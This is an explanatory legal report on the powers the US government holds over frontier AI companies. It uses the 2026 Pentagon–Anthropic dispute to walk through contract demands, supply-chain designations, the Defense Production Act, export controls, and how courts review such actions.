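# Legal and coercive powers governments hold over their own frontier AI companies

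## What governments can demand of an AI company, and on what authority

Governments hold many legal powers over companies in their territory, and nearly all of those powers apply to companies that build artificial intelligence. In the United States, federal officials can order a firm to supply goods or hand over information, stop its exports, exclude it from public contracts, review its investors, use its patents, sue it, or in extreme cases try to seize it. Congress can also pass new laws. It wrote most of the existing powers with other industries in mind, and before 2026 officials had rarely used them on frontier AI companies, the firms that train and serve the most capable general-purpose AI models. In 2026, the US government took two coercive actions against one such company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

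### The Anthropic dispute up to February 26, 2026

The conflict grew out of a contract. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced awards worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. (The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which government and court documents from 2026 call the Department of War.) Anthropic described its award as a two-year agreement to build prototypes for national security work.

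Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work was looser than its commercial one and permitted, for instance, analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see the Pentagon's prompts.

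In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the platform that gives Pentagon staff access to AI models. Pentagon officials told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. From December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

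Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy on January 9, 2026, when he ordered officials in a strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026) to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by early July. At a meeting on February 24, he gave Anthropic only until the afternoon of February 27 to agree. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law on defense orders, to compel Anthropic to supply its AI without the restrictions.

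The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, publicly defended its request as "simple" and "common-sense" and said that no company would dictate the terms of the department's operational decisions, as Salcedo (2026) reported in *Pentagon's Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*. He also denied that the military wanted either of the disputed uses. He said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (Fortune, 2026). OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026) reports his argument that unrestricted use would keep the company from "jeopardizing critical military operations". Michael later gave an example of this concern in a court declaration. He said that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders had indicated that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real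 time to get an exception to one of its limits.

Anthropic refused on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and gave a different reason for each limit. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind, because agencies can already legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and powerful AI can assemble those records into a picture of any person's life, automatically and for the whole population. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly technical. He said such weapons might one day be critical to national defense, but that current models were too unreliable to select and engage targets without a human. He also said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability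 research, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

Since Parnell disclaimed both uses, the disputed clause would matter only if the government later wanted something that it considered lawful but Anthropic did not consider safe or right. Amodei's example of purchased data shows how this could happen. If a program built on bought records is legal, an "all lawful uses" clause permits it, whatever a spokesman has said about the government's current intentions. The Pentagon also had a reasonable concern, because a general who plans an operation around a tool does not want to learn midway that the supplier reads the contract differently. But a supplier that cannot see or switch off the model has only the contract to rely on, so the "veto" that Hegseth objected to amounted to a right to complain, sue or decline the next order. The Pentagon went ahead with the designation, and litigation over it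 was still under way in November 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Demands and sources of power

The demand for "all lawful uses" concerned the terms of supply. Officials may want other things from an AI company, and the law treats those demands differently. For example, the power to make a company report its test results does not include the power to stop it from releasing the model.

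The authority comes from one of five sources. The simplest is purchasing, since a government that is a customer may set terms and buy elsewhere. In the Anthropic dispute, Amodei and the district court, which ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, both accepted that the Pentagon may choose its contractors. The second is licensing, which covers activities that require government permission, such as exporting controlled technology or holding classified information. Officials can apply pressure by withholding that permission. Third, standing statutes, including the DPA and the antitrust laws, are available without a declared emergency. Fourth, emergency statutes become available once the president declares that a certain kind of threat exists. Finally, new legislation can reach furthest, but it needs a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or enough votes to override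 a veto.

| What the government wants | What that means for an AI company | Main sources of power |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Reports on training, test results and security | Standing statutes (the DPA's information power); contract terms; new legislation |
| Supply on its terms | Government orders first, or service without usage limits | Purchasing; standing statutes (priority orders under the DPA) |
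| A changed model | Retraining, or removal of refusals and filters | Purchasing; the DPA, on a contested reading; new legislation |
| A delayed or blocked release | No access for foreigners, or for anyone | Licensing (export controls); emergency statutes; new legislation |
| Different owners | A foreign investor sells out, or a merger fails | Standing statutes (foreign-investment review, antitrust) |
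| The technology itself | Patents, trade secrets, model weights | Standing statutes on government use of patents; appropriation with compensation; new legislation |
| Control of the company | Officials direct the managers or run the facilities | Emergency statutes, on a contested reading; new legislation |

Model weights (sixth row) are the numbers set during a model's training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

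People use "removing safeguards" to mean both supplying a model on the government's terms and changing the model itself, so the two are easy to confuse. The Pentagon's request in February largely called for a different contract. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. A new contract would not have fixed this, because Anthropic had to work with its partners on the product before the agency could use it as needed. A legal power to demand priority service does not obviously include a power to demand this kind of engineering.

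The fullest survey of how far existing powers go in combination is *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memorandum from LawAI, a legal research institute. Its short answer was that the executive branch could not track and license advanced AI without new legislation. It rated the DPA, export controls, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (a law on economic measures against foreign threats), conditions on federal funding and consumer protection law as the most promising partial tools. It rated foreign-investment review, antitrust law and a section of the Communications Act of 1934 lower. But LawAI was assessing a general licensing regime. A government that wants one thing from one company needs much less, and may be able to hurt the company with powers too narrow to support such a regime.

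Officials can also use one power to get what another would not give them. If Anthropic rejected the contract clause, the Pentagon's direct remedy was to buy from another company. To make refusal more damaging, the Pentagon also threatened to use the designation and the DPA, which were outside the purchasing relationship. Before the deadline, a senior defense official promised to "make sure they pay a price". Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, quotes the remark in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* and reads it as evidence of retaliation. Such remarks increase the pressure on a company, but the company may later cite them in court to show that the stated legal reason was not the real one.

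### What a frontier AI company depends on

The contract itself gave the Pentagon little leverage over Anthropic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's filing for a public share sale, reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand by October 2026. The contract's full $200 million ceiling is about 0.15 percent of that. To influence a company with that much money, a government needs power over things the company cannot easily replace.

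Anthropic relies on a handful of outside firms for chips and buildings, and Mowshowitz puts its commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the financial newsletter capefearadvisors, traced some of the arrangements through the suppliers' filings. They include a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky site, and a financing vehicle with some $35 billion of debt that bought Google chips and leases them back to Anthropic. The government could therefore put pressure on Anthropic through its suppliers. LawAI's survey mentions proposals to use the Defense Production Act to put government chip orders ahead of private buyers' contracts, and a more speculative proposal to allocate scarce chips only to developers that meet federal requirements. LawAI thought the allocation scheme unlikely, and no administration has used the allocation power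 since the end of the Cold War.

Foreign staff and foreign customers expose a company to export controls. US rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"), so a company may need a license before its own foreign engineers can work with that technology. Export controls can also stop sales. After an export-control order in June 2026, Anthropic could no longer offer its newest models. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) called such controls a powerful tool of leverage, but said they lead foreign countries and companies to start looking for alternatives. That hurts both the American firm and a government that wants the world to use American AI.

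Governments can also put pressure on an AI company through customers and partners that do government work. Palantir, a defense software company, has built Anthropic's Claude into its products on classified networks, and Amazon's cloud service hosts the versions made for national security agencies. If officials make it risky for contractors to deal with an AI company, they threaten both its sales and its infrastructure. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that soon after the government acted against Anthropic, more than a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

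The amount of money at stake is disputed. Anthropic told the court that it could lose between half and all of its defense-related revenue, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. Yet in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) had assured customers that the vast majority of them were unaffected. An appeals court cited that assurance in April. The judges called the financial harm "not fully clear" and pointed to signs that the refusal had won Anthropic new users, in a passage reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The two claims differ because Amodei was describing the narrow letter he had received, while the figure in billions was based on Anthropic losing all business with federal agencies and defense contractors. A company under threat has reason to reassure its customers and to emphasize the harm in court, and each audience can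 read what it told the other.

A pending share sale makes Anthropic more exposed to government pressure. Semafor observed in June that it is hard to take a company worth nearly $1 trillion public while one of its key products is off the market. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the prospectus Anthropic filed in October listed the Pentagon among the risks to investors.

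A government can pressure such a company more easily than it can run it. According to the district court, nobody can update Claude like ordinary software; Anthropic has to train a new model and replace the old one. Once a model is running on Pentagon systems, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down, so the government could keep using it. But in his January memorandum, Hegseth says that the Pentagon cannot work with models that are "months or years old" and asks for new ones within 30 days of their public release. By that standard, seized weights would be out of date almost at once. The government needs the next model, and therefore the people who train it.

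Those people can resign. Semafor found that most of Anthropic's fights with the White House had improved its standing with the engineers it was trying to recruit, which suggests that the staff whose work gives the company its value would resist a forced takeover. The government has few replacements available. The DPA allows agencies to keep a reserve of outside executives for national emergencies, but LawAI found no active units and described the program as something of a failure.

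The government also depends on its supplier, but that dependence fades, and a company may be irreplaceable for only a few months. The defense official whom Duffy quotes complained that disentangling Anthropic's tools from military systems would be painful. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models.

### Four questions to ask of any threat

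A company that receives a demand, or an official considering making one, can assess it by asking what law authorizes it, what finding someone must make first, how soon it takes effect, and who can stop it.

Officials do not always say which statute they are using. Duffy noted that when Hegseth announced the designation, the Pentagon had not identified one. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI required reports from developers under the Defense Production Act but did not name the provision, so LawAI had to infer it from the order's wording and later agency statements. The choice of statute determines the procedure, the scope of the order and the court that hears a challenge.

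The finding officials must make before using a power can range from almost nothing to a serious obstacle. The Pentagon can buy from another vendor without finding anything wrong with the first. The DPA lets the president collect whatever information he deems necessary to administer the act. To subsidize production under the same law, he must personally determine that the product is essential to national defense and that the subsidy is the most cost-effective and expedient way to get it. A demanding finding slows officials down and leaves a written record that a judge can compare with their public statements.

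An order takes legal effect on a date set by the statute or the order itself, but customers and investors react to the announcement. A threat can therefore damage a company even if it would fail in court. Anthropic won its first court order 27 days after the government's public announcements of February 27, and by then contractors were reviewing their reliance on Claude.

The company can sometimes end a confrontation with the government by giving in or walking out, and the officials who issued an order can withdraw it. Congress can change the law but seldom acts quickly enough to meet an ultimatum's deadline. In February, four senators, the leaders of the Armed Services Committee and of defense appropriations from both parties, wrote to ask the two sides to keep talking, but their letter arrived when the talks were about to end. The courts are the remaining option. LawAI declined to estimate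 the government's chances in court for any of the powers it surveyed because the outcome would depend too heavily on how officials used them.

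## How courts decide whether a government action stands

Before a judge will consider whether a federal order is lawful, the company challenging it must sue in the right court, show that the order harms it, and show that the government has made a decision, not just threatened one. Because a final judgment can take more than a year, the company usually also asks the judge to halt the order in the meantime.

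### Getting into court

Most challenges begin in a federal district court under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 law on how agencies make decisions and how courts review those decisions. Congress has sent some disputes to other courts. The Court of International Trade hears tariff cases, and the Court of Federal Claims hears most claims for money under federal contracts or for property the government has taken. Challenges to one kind of supply-chain order go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to litigate in two courts at once. Congress has barred most APA review of export-control orders.

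A company that sues in the wrong court can lose even when it is right about the law. In 2025, two small businesses persuaded a district judge in Washington that President Trump could not impose tariffs under an emergency statute. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court agreed with them about the statute but ordered their suit dismissed, because only the Court of International Trade could hear it. The tariffs were still struck down because five other businesses and 12 states had sued in that court. An AI company with a federal contract faces a similar risk. Government lawyers can argue that its complaint is really about the contract and belongs in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but can rarely order an agency to change course. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in two 2025 emergency orders on canceled federal grants.

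The company also needs standing, meaning a concrete injury that the order causes and that a judge can remedy. The target of an order nearly always has it. A customer that loses access to a model may have it too, but an investor whose shares fall usually has to leave the suit to the company.

Under the APA, the challenger must normally point to a "final" agency action. The Supreme Court held in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) that an action is final when the agency has finished deciding and legal consequences follow from the decision. Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic in February 2026 would probably have failed this test, because he had not yet chosen what to do. A signed order usually passes. Social media posts are harder to classify, and their status may depend largely on whether agencies carry them out as instructions. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not an "agency" under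 the APA, so companies challenging his orders sue the officials who carry them out.

### Halting an order before judgment

A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours or days, but it normally expires after two weeks unless the judge extends it. A preliminary injunction lasts until the judge decides the case. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a company that wants one must show that:

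- it is likely to win the case;
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction;
- the balance of hardships between the two sides favors it; and
- an injunction is in the public interest.

In *Winter*, a national security case, environmental groups had obtained limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California because the sound can injure whales. The Supreme Court lifted the disputed limits. Even assuming the animals would suffer irreparable harm, it gave more weight to senior officers' testimony that the limits would damage training. A company that tries to stop a Pentagon order would probably face similar testimony.

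Harm is irreparable if money cannot make up for it later. When President Truman seized the steel industry, his lawyers said that the owners could wait and claim compensation. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court doubted that the owners could recover anything for an unlawful seizure, and said that the damage to a going business would be hard or impossible to measure. An AI company can make the same argument about the business it loses when customers switch to a rival and never return.

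A stay suspends an order or a lower court's ruling while judges review it. Under *Nken v. Holder* (2009), they consider whether the applicant has made a strong showing that it will win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay would substantially injure others, and where the public interest lies. The first two factors matter most. A company asks for a stay when Congress has sent its case directly to an appeals court. Anthropic requested one, and a D.C. Circuit panel denied it on April 8, 2026, in an order that The Volokh Conspiracy reproduced.

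When the government loses early in a case, it asks for a stay, which can keep the company's victory from having any practical effect. The steel companies won an injunction on April 30, 1952, and an appeals court stayed it the same day. The businesses that challenged the tariffs won in the trial courts in late May 2025, but stays kept the tariffs in force until the Supreme Court ruled almost nine months later.

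| Dispute | Government acts | First ruling | Later ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure | April 8, 1952 | April 30, 1952 (22 days) | Supreme Court, June 2, 1952 (55 days) |
| Emergency tariffs | February and April 2025 | Late May 2025, about six weeks after the suits began | Supreme Court, February 20, 2026 |
| Anthropic's designation | February 27 and March 3, 2026 | March 26, 2026 (27 days after the announcement) | Litigation continued in November 2026 |
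| Hesai's listing | January 2024 | July 2025 (18 months) | D.C. Circuit, August 2026 (31 months) |

At the ordinary pace, a court challenge can take years. The D.C. Circuit (2026) ruled on an appeal by Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars, more than two and a half years after the Pentagon put the company on a public list of "Chinese military companies". An AI company's models may be out of date within months, so the ruling on emergency relief may matter more to it than the final judgment.

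If the company wins outright, the judge can declare the order unlawful, forbid officials to enforce it, or set it aside. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court limited injunctions to what the parties who sued need for complete relief. This limit matters little to a company that is the only target, but other firms under similar orders may have to bring their own suits. The Administrative Procedure Act does not provide for damages, so a company seldom recovers the revenue it lost while an unlawful order was in force. The agency may also try again with better reasons or a fairer procedure, and a ruling that strikes down a blacklisting does not require the Pentagon to buy the company's product.

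### The steel seizure and the limits of presidential power

*Youngstown* is also the leading case on whether the government had the power to act at all. In late 1951, during the Korean War, the steel companies and their workers could not agree on a new contract. Truman referred the dispute to a federal wage board, which could not settle it, and the union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9, 1952. A few hours before the deadline, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers under his direction. Truman reported to Congress the next morning and again 12 days later, but Congress took no action.

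The companies obeyed under protest and sued Sawyer. Government lawyers argued that a halt in steel production would endanger the nation and that the president had "inherent power" to prevent it. The Court ruled against the government 6–3. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Two statutes allowed seizures under certain conditions. One was the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic 74 years later. The government admitted that it had not met the conditions and called the DPA's seizure procedure too cumbersome and slow for the crisis. In 1947, Congress had also considered allowing seizures to end strikes and voted against it.

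Later courts have relied less on Black's opinion than on the one that Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, wrote for himself. Justice Robert Jackson, a former attorney general, sorted presidential actions by their relation to the will of Congress:

1. The president acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress. His power is then at its maximum, and anyone who challenges him carries a heavy burden.
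2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president can rely only on his own constitutional powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends more on events than on theory.
3. The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. His power is then at its lowest, and judges can uphold him only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

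Jackson placed the steel seizure in the last group, because Congress had already written rules for taking over industrial property and Truman had ignored them.

When the government acts against an AI company, its lawyers will almost always cite a statute and argue that the president's legal position is strong because Congress authorized the action. The company will reply that the statute does not cover the order, and that Congress implicitly refused the wider power by granting a narrower one.

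### Who decides what a statute means

The *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 case, required federal judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, even if they would have read it differently. The Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), holding that the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to use their own judgment about what a law means.

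Judges may still consider the agency's view. The Court said that an interpretation carries more weight if officials adopted it around the time Congress passed the law and have kept to it since. This weakens the government's case when it finds a new use for an old statute. If officials claimed in 2026 that a 1950 law lets them order a company to retrain an AI model, they could not point to decades of consistent practice.

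After *Loper Bright*, the APA still requires judges to review an agency's factual findings and policy choices deferentially. Congress can also expressly give officials discretion, as it did with the DPA's information power. The judge then decides the limits of that discretion and checks that the officials reasoned sensibly within them. If an agency excludes an AI supplier as a security risk, it gets no special deference on whether the word "risk" in the statute can cover a supplier that openly refuses a contract term, because that is a question of law. The agency has a large advantage if the dispute is over whether the supplier might tamper with a military system, because that is a prediction about facts.

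The *Loper Bright* opinion contains little about national security, and legal scholars disagree about how firmly judges will apply it. Donohue (2026), in the *Stanford Law Review*, sees it as part of a wider trend in which judges have become less willing to defer on security matters. By contrast, the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Update on VanDerStok "Deference"* (2025) argues that in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), a case about gun kits, the Supreme Court seemed to apply a test so favorable to agencies that it is irreconcilable with *Loper Bright*. Government lawyers soon began citing the case. But the challengers in *VanDerStok* attacked a general rule in all its applications, so a company contesting an order addressed to it alone can argue that the case does not apply.

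### Major questions and national security

The major questions doctrine requires officials who claim a power of vast economic or political significance to point to clear authorization from Congress. A plausible reading of vague words is not enough. The Supreme Court has used the doctrine to block the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt, a forced shift away from coal power, and a vaccine mandate for 84 million workers. Judges also consider whether officials have used the law this way before and whether the subject fits the agency's expertise.

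Until 2026, the Court had never applied the doctrine to foreign affairs or national security. Justice Brett Kavanaugh defended that practice in a solo concurrence in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a case about telephone subsidies. He argued that the doctrine is a way of estimating what Congress meant, and that in security matters Congress usually means to give the president wide latitude and states explicitly any limits it wants. He added that the president has some constitutional power of his own in these fields and so depends less on authority from Congress.

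The tariff case tested this argument. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president "regulate" imports once he has declared an emergency over a foreign threat. Trump used it to tax goods from almost every country. On February 20, 2026, in *Learning Resources*, the Court held 6–3 that the act does not authorize tariffs, but the six justices in the majority disagreed about why.

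| Justices | Does IEEPA authorize tariffs? | Role of the major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | It applies, even to an emergency law that touches foreign affairs |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | Unnecessary; ordinary reading of the statute is enough |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | It does not apply to foreign affairs, and Congress was clear enough anyway |

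Chief Justice John Roberts rejected an exception for emergencies, quoting Jackson's suspicion that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". He answered the foreign affairs argument more narrowly, writing that the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress alone, so nobody should expect Congress to hand it over in vague language, "whatever may be said of other powers that implicate foreign affairs". In dissent, Kavanaugh listed past cases whose outcomes he thought the doctrine would have changed. In one, from 1981, the Court let President Reagan suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran as part of the hostage settlement, while conceding that no statute specifically allowed the suspension.

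Kavanaugh also noted that only three justices had applied the doctrine to foreign affairs, while three had not relied on it and three would exclude it from the field. He concluded that whether it applies there "remains at least an open question". Lawfare, a publication on national security law, likewise found the Court divided over whether a security context exempts the president from the doctrine. A law professor writing on The Volokh Conspiracy agreed with Kavanaugh, partly because early Congresses often delegated power over foreign commerce to the president.

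Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson ruled against Trump without needing the doctrine, so the vote count is less favorable to the government than it looks. If officials stretch a security statute too far, a company can offer Roberts's argument to three justices and ordinary interpretation to three others. Both arguments would fail if the statute's words plainly cover the order. IEEPA, for instance, expressly lets the president "prohibit" certain exports in which a foreigner has an interest, and such a ban would be much easier to defend than a tariff.

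The outcome will also depend heavily on whether judges see an order as a matter of foreign or domestic affairs. Kavanaugh quoted Jackson to show that Congress may delegate more freely in external affairs. But Jackson wrote in the steel case that he would give presidents the widest latitude only when they use military power against the outside world, and none when they turn it inward on a lawful economic dispute. The Supreme Court rejected the steel seizure even though the government justified it by a foreign war. An order that keeps a model from users in China would probably count as foreign affairs, but one that forces an American company to drop its safeguards for American users is closer to the steel case, even if officials justify it by competition with China.

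The government might also argue that an order to one company is too small to raise a major question. That argument would be hard to make for a permit system covering the whole industry. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the major questions doctrine would require Congress to pass a new law before an agency could license AI models.

### Fair procedure

Even an official with the power to act may have to follow a fair procedure. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take away life, liberty or property without "due process of law", which usually means notice and a chance to respond. A company must first show that it has something the clause protects. A patent, a lease or money owed under a contract counts as property, but the hope of winning the next contract does not. Damage to reputation counts only if the government also takes away some legal right or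 status.

The judge then decides how much process the company should have had. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), this depends on how much the company stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, how much additional safeguards would reduce that risk, and how much they would burden the government. Where delay would be dangerous, officials can often act first and hold the hearing afterward. They can also withhold classified evidence. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a case about a foreign-owned wind farm, the D.C. Circuit held that the government had to share only the unclassified evidence and let the company respond to it.

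Agencies sometimes act without giving a company notice or a hearing. The Pentagon listed Hesai without either, according to Todd (2026) in *Litigators of the Week*. A company that wins on due process alone usually gets a hearing, after which the agency may reach the same decision. It is unclear whether an AI company has any protected right to release a new model. Mark and Scher expect few due process problems from a licensing system, but they advise lawmakers to define what a company is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

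### Retaliation and informal threats

Under the First Amendment, officials may not use a lawful power to punish someone for protected speech. A company claiming retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech caused the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech. The Supreme Court extended this protection to government contractors in 1996, though it told judges to respect the government's legitimate interests as a buyer.

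Causation may be the hardest element for AI companies. A chief executive's public essay on surveillance is protected speech, but refusing to sign a contract clause looks more like ordinary bargaining, and the government may reject a supplier for it. When both happen in the same week, the company will attribute the government's action to the essay, and the government will attribute it to the refusal. Officials' own remarks, such as the promise to make Anthropic "pay a price", can then hurt their case. The government's best reply is that the refusal alone would have led a reasonable buyer to take the same steps. That reply works better for a canceled contract than for a measure that also drives away the company's private customers.

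Officials can also punish a speaker without issuing an order, by pressuring the businesses it depends on. The National Rifle Association (NRA) accused Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, of doing this in 2018. According to the NRA, she told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would go easier on unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. She also urged banks and insurers in official letters to reconsider their ties to the NRA. In 2024, the Supreme Court held unanimously that the NRA had a plausible First Amendment claim (SCOTUSblog, *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*). Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that officials may criticize a speaker and try to persuade others, but may not "use the power of the State to punish or suppress disfavored expression" (JURIST, *SCOTUS unanimously backs NRA on First Amendment ruling*, 2024).

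Judges distinguish persuasion from coercion by looking at the official's tone, whether she has regulatory power over the listener, whether the listener took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences. If a federal official warned a cloud provider that it could lose its own contracts unless it dropped an AI company that had criticized the government, the AI company could sue over that coercion without waiting for a formal decision about itself.

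The NRA's victory brought it no money. In 2025 a federal appeals court dismissed its suit because officials are immune from damages unless earlier cases clearly established that their conduct was illegal. That immunity does not block an injunction, so a company facing similar pressure does better to sue early and ask the judge to order officials to stop.

### How far judges should defer on national security

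The best argument for deference rests on officials' expertise and accountability. Officials see classified intelligence and deal with threats every day, while a judge sees one case and a selective record. Many security decisions are also predictions, which nobody can prove in advance. A judge who wrongly upholds an order loses a company money, but one who wrongly blocks it may expose the country to an attack that the order would have prevented. Voters can remove a president for poor judgment, but they cannot remove a federal judge. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Judicial Review of Pretextual National Security Rationales* (2026) accepts both expertise and accountability as reasons for some deference. The Supreme Court has deferred most on security clearances, where *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) leaves judges very little to review.

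The argument against deference is that it encourages agencies with weak cases to call them security matters, a temptation the Harvard program warns about. Congress is a poor substitute for the courts. As Roberts pointed out in the tariff case, Congress needs a veto-proof majority to end an emergency against the president's wishes, and an emergency declared over the Iranian hostage crisis was still in force more than four decades later. The government's claim to superior expertise is also weaker for AI than for troop movements or spy networks, because the company that trained a model often knows more about its behavior than the agency that buys it.

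Courts have strong reason to defer to officials who are predicting what a foreign adversary will do, but much less when the dispute is about what a statute means, whether the agency followed its own procedure, or why it acted, since judges settle such questions in every other field. Motive is the most delicate of these. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries despite the president's hostile remarks about Muslims, because it could find a plausible security reason for the policy. A year later, in a case about the census, it rejected a cabinet secretary's official explanation after internal records showed that he had decided first and looked for a reason afterward.

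## Making a company report on its models or submit them for review

Officials who want to know how an AI model behaves can use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to order its developer to report on it, or they can invite the developer to submit the model for testing. President Biden ordered such reports in 2023. President Trump revoked that order in 2025 and set up a voluntary review in June 2026. Within weeks, OpenAI was holding back a new model at the White House's request.

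### What section 705 reaches

Section 705 of the DPA lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He can require reports, make a company keep records, inspect its books, premises and property, and question people under oath. The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer or enforce the DPA. The power lasts while the DPA is in effect and for two years afterward.

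Presidents have delegated this power to agency heads. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls, uses it mainly to survey industries such as semiconductors and rocket engines. Before BIS sends a survey, officials must define its scope and purpose and make sure no other responsible agency already has adequate data. Companies then receive a questionnaire with a deadline.

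If a company defies a subpoena, the government can ask a federal court in any district where the company does business to order compliance, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. These cases are hard for companies to win. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that courts should enforce an agency's demand if the agency has authority to make it, the demand is not too vague, and the information is reasonably relevant.

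Anyone who willfully refuses to comply faces up to a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. The fine is negligible for a frontier AI company, but the executive who signed the refusal could go to prison. A judge can also impose contempt fines that increase daily until the company complies.

A company can ask for confidential treatment of what it submits. Officials may then disclose the information only if the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defense, and an official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalties. But section 705 does not restrict how officials use the information, so it does not stop BIS from deciding that a model needs an export license based on a test result in a survey response.

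### The 2023 reporting order

On October 30, 2023, Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from AI developers. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) set the threshold at 10^26 computing operations used in training, more than any released model was thought to have needed at the time. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Developers had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model cause harm. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too. By late January 2024, the White House had announced that Commerce was using the Defense Production Act to collect this information.

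BIS proposed a permanent version in September 2024. It would have required a company to tell the bureau each quarter whether it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a cluster above a set size, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then have sent the company detailed questions, with 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up. For the next seven quarters, the company would have had to report again or confirm that it had nothing new to report. BIS expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

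Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). BIS had not issued a final rule by then, so the quarterly reporting requirement never took effect. The revocation did not change Section 705, and any president can use it for the same purpose without asking Congress.

### Industry studies or continuing oversight

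Opponents of Biden's order objected that section 705 lets the government study an industry but not supervise it. In 2003, Congress added that the power "includes" gathering information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Unlike a study, the reports that BIS proposed had no end date. The section also ties every request to the administration of the DPA, a law about industrial supply, and whether a chatbot would help a terrorist build a weapon seems to have little to do with supply.

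The argument from the 2003 sentence is weak because "includes" introduces an example, not a limit. The older text already lets the president require reports and record-keeping by regulation, which sounds like a continuing duty. In *Morton Salt*, the Supreme Court also upheld an order requiring companies to file reports showing that they were still obeying an earlier decree.

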